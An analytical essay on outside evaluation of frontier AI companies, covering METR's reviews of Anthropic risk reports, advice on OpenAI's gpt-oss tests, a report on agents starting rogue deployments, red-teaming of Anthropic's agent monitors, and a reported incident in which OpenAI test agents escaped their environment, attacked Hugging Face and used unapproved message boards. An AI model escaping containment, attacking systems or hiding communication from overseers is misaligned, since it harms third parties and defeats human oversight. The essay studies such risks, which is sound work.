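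METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on biological weapons, so its reviewers did not have the chance to catch the gap there. But an outsider who sat with the team beforehand might have asked for a list of everyone who could use the models. That request is easy to make and would have pointed towards the gap.

Even that would not have helped with problems the company itself had not noticed. The office of US Representative Casar wrote in a letter to Anthropic that one incident during model testing in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure two days earlier rather than by any of Anthropic's reviewers.

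#### Criticism from a model and a blogger

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the misalignment section. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. It judged the section largely faithful but found part of it more reassuring than the full record supported. It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident.

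The company called these criticisms fair and published them without correcting the assessment, saying it had lacked the time to deal with the first two in more detail. A model reviewing an assessment of itself and related models is not independent, but this one had access to a wider range of internal material than METR had described receiving for its earlier reviews.

Anthropic had listed eight routes by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely to succeed. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind, blocking those routes is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a ninth that nobody has thought of. METR, by contrast, had agreed in both sabotage reviews that low risk across the listed routes meant low sabotage risk overall.

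I find the blogger's objection persuasive, particularly after the episode with the contractor platforms. A list can look complete to its writers and to a careful reader if neither has come across the missing item. However, the blogger didn't establish that a serious ninth route exists, and accepted that Anthropic's overall rating of "low" was reasonable.

#### The reviews that came later

METR reviewed two sections of the August report after publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto and again removed nothing.

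METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR was now questioning a finding about the models themselves.

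Readers can't fully check who was right. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. With greater access, METR saw more evidence than it could publish, so readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust.

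## Outside help during a frontier AI company's assessment

METR read Anthropic's reports after the company had run its survey and drafted its argument, too late to change the questions. Outsiders have also got involved while an AI company was still planning its tests or while the systems were in use. In most of these cases the outsiders wrote up the findings themselves, so they weren't facilitating in the strict sense. The closest case to facilitation is from 2025, when OpenAI took outside advice on its tests but ran them itself and took responsibility for the results.

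### Advice on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further. A malicious user might train it to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and OpenAI couldn't take it back. Before the release, the company's staff therefore trained the model as such a user might and measured whether it became capable enough to reach "High", a threshold in OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities.

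OpenAI first tried the method on another of its models, o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the company then showed a draft paper and unpublished details of the training data to METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. It also gave them an hour to question the paper's authors. The reviewers sent their recommendations before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

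| Recommendations | Made | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, by OpenAI's count | 22 | 11 |
| Those that reviewers labelled urgent, by OpenAI's count | 12 | 9 |
| METR's, by OpenAI's count | 17 | 9 |
| METR's, by METR's count | 17 | 8 |
| METR's urgent ones, by METR's count | 6 | 5, and one in part |

OpenAI adopted three quarters of the urgent recommendations but only two of the other ten. The counts of 8 and 9 probably differ because METR considered one urgent item only partly addressed. The totals are consistent only if OpenAI merged overlapping suggestions. METR made 17, which leaves five for the other reviewers, but those reviewers would have had to label six as urgent.

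Some of the advice made the results more trustworthy. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the experts' scores on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, might decide whether a new model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks on that test. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) records that an earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added a similar test with unpublished questions and reported refusals separately from failed attempts.

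A high adoption rate isn't always good, because some advice is wrong. One reviewer suggested dropping the laboratory test from the thresholds because it covered real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI declined because that would have left a major gap. But cost also seems to have mattered. According to METR's table, OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's full ability, but only two of its six for additional tests.

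OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High. It's unclear whether the advice affected that conclusion, because OpenAI has not published what its staff would have concluded without it. Readers could learn a good deal by comparing the early draft with the final paper, but OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR originally mentioned differences between the two in its account of the review, but removed the passage at OpenAI's request.

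OpenAI fully adopted all but one of METR's six urgent recommendations. The one it did not fully adopt asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them or explain the reasoning behind them. METR could therefore help improve the measurements without knowing what result would have changed the rating.

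OpenAI also limited the scope of the advice. Suggestions had to concern the tests and be feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it chose a review of methods because few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such experiments. That is a sensible reason to advise on a company's tests instead of repeating them, but it doesn't explain why the thresholds had to stay secret.

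### Four companies in the Frontier Risk Report

METR controlled much more of the process for its Frontier Risk Report. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, often for hours without supervision. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without any human's knowledge or permission.

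Each of the four companies let METR test its most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about what their models could do, how they used AI internally and how they monitored that use. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which unpublished facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report covering all of them. It concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

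The questionnaire provided some of the guidance a facilitator would, since each company had to write down information on topics an outsider had chosen. But METR drew the conclusions, and the companies had written no earlier version to compare them with, so the report can't show how many of these risks the companies would have listed unaided.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could remove or anonymise their own unpublished information. METR explicitly mentioned such removals only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw silently before agreeing to disclose anything.

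Letting companies withdraw silently can distort the public record even if every published sentence is true. Suppose METR assesses 20 companies and finds a serious problem at five. If three of those five leave silently, readers see a serious problem at two of 17 companies, or 12% instead of 25%. Nothing suggests that a company left the 2026 exercise, but readers might not know if one had.

Another limit was METR's reliance on good relationships with the companies. One reader commented below the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR said this reliance had affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

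### Working inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators worked on site at AI companies, and proposes rules for future ones. Several of the authors work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The authors favour the approach, and their evidence from AI companies comes mainly from these two cases.

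#### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. An Anthropic employee had initiated the collaboration. The evaluator attacked the system to see whether harmful behaviour could escape notice, and METR reported "several novel vulnerabilities". Some concerned which activity the monitors covered, and others how reliably they recognised harmful behaviour. Anthropic fixed one gap less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

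This case is better evidence than METR's reviews of Anthropic's written reports that an outsider can make findings more complete. Those reviews mostly exposed weak reasoning, while here the evaluator found problems that nobody at the company seems to have known about. METR said one of them was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider who only read a document or tested the model from outside the company would probably have missed it.

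Anthropic didn't give a second person the same task. An employee with three free weeks and instructions to attack the system might have found as many weaknesses as the evaluator did. Nobody knows how many, if any, the evaluator missed.

The evaluator also seems to have left out the later stages of monitoring, when someone reads the warnings and acts on them. Charnock and colleagues note that METR doesn't mention any test of these stages in its account, and that Anthropic itself says it has not extensively evaluated human review of the warnings.

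#### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had earlier reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests in which the attack began. A company can report very high coverage and still overlook the most important traffic. An outsider might have asked what the unmonitored traffic contained.

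OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records for the third visit, including some the investigators already had.

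The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit, and their work was visibly better the second and third time. In South Africa, wildlife specialists who came in only once blamed the timing for some of their own poor work. However, the investigators here also had more data and more time when they returned, so the improvement can't be credited to the repeated visits alone.

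By the end they had about 1,300 records and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, and had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Their access was still more limited than an employee's in some ways. They could request data but couldn't take it directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also couldn't question the main model involved, although OpenAI said its own researchers had lost access to it too. They had so much text to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

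OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI also set the period to study, from 26 June to 13 July. Its staff had said elsewhere that agents had been using unapproved message boards since May, and that the breach of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could describe what the agents did during the study period much better than they could judge whether OpenAI had managed the risk well.

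OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the outsiders' 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company's report is a self-assessment partly informed by the outsiders' work, but they did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

### Who decides what readers see

The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements with what Charnock and colleagues recommend. It omits the three-week assessment because METR and Anthropic have published too little about its terms.

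| | Advice on gpt-oss | Frontier Risk Report | Investigation at OpenAI | Recommended for embedded assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set it | METR designed the exercise | Agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates | At least agent monitoring, agent security and model alignment |
| Access | A draft, data details, test records and one hour of questions | Internal models, their reasoning and unpublished information | Records that OpenAI supplied, and its researchers | The same as staff doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
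| Redaction | OpenAI approved the whole text | Companies could remove their own unpublished information | OpenAI could remove almost any unpublished information | Sensitive information only, never a finding because it is unfavourable |
| Publication | Only with OpenAI's approval | METR's decision | METR's text, after redaction | The evaluator's decision, at least every three months |
| Withdrawal | No public terms | Silent, before disclosure | No public terms | No right to block the findings |

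An evaluator with wide access may still tell the public little. At OpenAI, METR saw more than a thousand unredacted records, but OpenAI could remove nearly any non-public information in them from METR's published report. OpenAI also suggested changes to the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some of them. METR stated that it mentioned every important redaction, which is reassuring, though readers have to trust its judgement of what was important.

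Charnock and colleagues also considered publishing only a summary, or only a statement that a review had taken place. They prefer detailed reports that include the evidence, the limits on the evaluators' access and any recommendations the company hasn't acted on. A bare statement could even do harm, because readers might take a company's decision to let evaluators in as proof that its safeguards were good.

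For the same reason, they want a named senior employee to be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepts and when it will carry them out. METR's public account of the Anthropic case describes no formal procedure for when the company refuses to fix a weakness. The quick repair there depended on Anthropic's willingness to make it.

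Their most demanding recommendation is that evaluators stay permanently. AI companies change their models, tools and monitoring so often that a three-week assessment is soon out of date. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and a continuous presence at the largest banks. Where a permanent team isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest regular visits that last as long as the work requires, with extra visits after serious incidents. They also discuss unannounced visits, which make it harder for a company to tidy up beforehand but are difficult to arrange when evaluators need vetting and company laptops.

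A permanent evaluator could also hear about risks that staff haven't raised with management, because people may tell their worries to someone they meet every day. But staff may also move sensitive conversations to places the evaluator can't see. Neither assessment measured which effect is stronger.

After the two assessments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Amodei's proposed limits on redaction resemble those in the last column of the table and would let readers see considerably more than OpenAI's terms did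 in August. But these promises are voluntary, and the companies could narrow or drop them.

### An adviser who was present and failed

An older case from military aviation shows that an outsider with a formal role and access to the work may still contribute almost nothing. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently written a safety case for the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had hired QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as an independent adviser.

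In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The two groups overlap, and the fire hazard that Haddon-Cave linked to the crash was in both. The company had nevertheless given its customer the impression that the work was complete.

Someone without special knowledge of aircraft could have found the problem by counting the open hazards. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to read the manufacturer's reports properly or check its work, had sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial meeting, and had then supported signing off the safety case. He also criticised the ministry's own project team. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

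The manufacturer had named the hazard but failed to assess it. Someone needed to go through the list of risks and ask what the company had done about each one, because a facilitator who asked for more risks would only have lengthened a list that already included this hazard. AI companies could easily copy this check by publishing how many of the risks in a safety case are still unresolved and having the outsider confirm the number.

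Unlike the Nimrod adviser, METR's investigators at OpenAI noticed that their records were incomplete and asked for more. Evaluators may become less vigilant as outside assessments become routine. One who has seen five quarterly reports without a serious finding might read the sixth less carefully, particularly if the model has been in use for months without an accident.

Haddon-Cave wanted future safety cases to be shorter and "home-grown", which favours having the people who run a system write about its risks. An outsider can then question them, provided the outsider has read the relevant documents.

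### Objections to letting outsiders in

Secrecy is the most obvious concern for AI companies. An evaluator working in the office may overhear things unrelated to the assessment and could later take that knowledge to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that on-site work can be safer than remote access, because the company doesn't have to send passwords or sensitive files over the internet. European banking inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank, and lawyers in American patent cases read the other side's source code on that side's secured computers. A waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would also help. Ordinary employees often face no such restriction, so evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than employees do.

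This addresses the worry about leaks better than the worry about embarrassment. A company that invites evaluators may have to admit that a safeguard it praised in public doesn't work, and a court might order the release of what the evaluators wrote. A more cautious competitor that doesn't invite them avoids both risks. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will largely have to bear this risk, since the purpose of the evaluation is to find such problems. That is fair, but it also explains why a purely voluntary system might attract the companies that need it least.

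The work is also expensive. In the six days at OpenAI, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and the company's researchers had to answer questions during a crisis. Standard contracts and a fixed contact person would reduce the administrative work. The expense may be small compared with the damage from the incident, which OpenAI said had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". That comparison favours using outsiders only if they would have prevented the incident, and an investigation that starts afterwards can't show this.

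A shortage of experts is harder to fix with money, at least in the short run. Few organisations can do this work, and a person who spends a year at one company isn't testing models elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to produce more evaluators over time. Until then, some of their recommendations conflict. They suggest rotating evaluators to keep them from becoming too friendly with the staff, but a newcomer needs time to learn the company's systems, and at Anthropic that knowledge exposed the least obvious weakness. They propose that colleagues who work elsewhere check the embedded team's findings, which seems a reasonable compromise and needs fewer people than full rotation.

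An evaluator that needs no money from a company may still depend on goodwill for future invitations. METR took no payment for the OpenAI investigation apart from the free credits, but it said its staff were conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. METR said this concern influenced decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions.

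Giving outsiders editorial control and the company only narrow redaction rights would weaken this pressure but not remove it, because the company would still decide whom to invite. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more truthfully when factories no longer chose or paid them and someone checked their results. None of the AI arrangements described so far has all three features.

### What companies and laws now require

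Most current commitments and laws call for testing, review or audit, but hardly any call for someone to guide the company while it looks for risks.

OpenAI set out new internal procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The timing is useful because the company can still hold the model back. But the reviewers are internal, so they depend on the same employer as the people whose work they review.

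The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. These evaluators produce their own evidence, which can contradict the company's, but they don't necessarily question staff or read the company's risk assessment.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. They must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor can establish that a company followed its procedures, but if those procedures overlook a risk, the company may pass the audit and still miss it. The company also hires the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

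California's SB 53 relies on self-assessment. Developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months by default. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators could publish on the same schedule, which would let officials compare the company's account with an outsider's.

Three federal proposals would go further, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer also reports that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get outside approval before releasing an advanced model.

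The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the only one of the three that would make embedded assessment a legal duty, and it would do the most to make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so companies' voluntary promises would have to cover the models they build until then.
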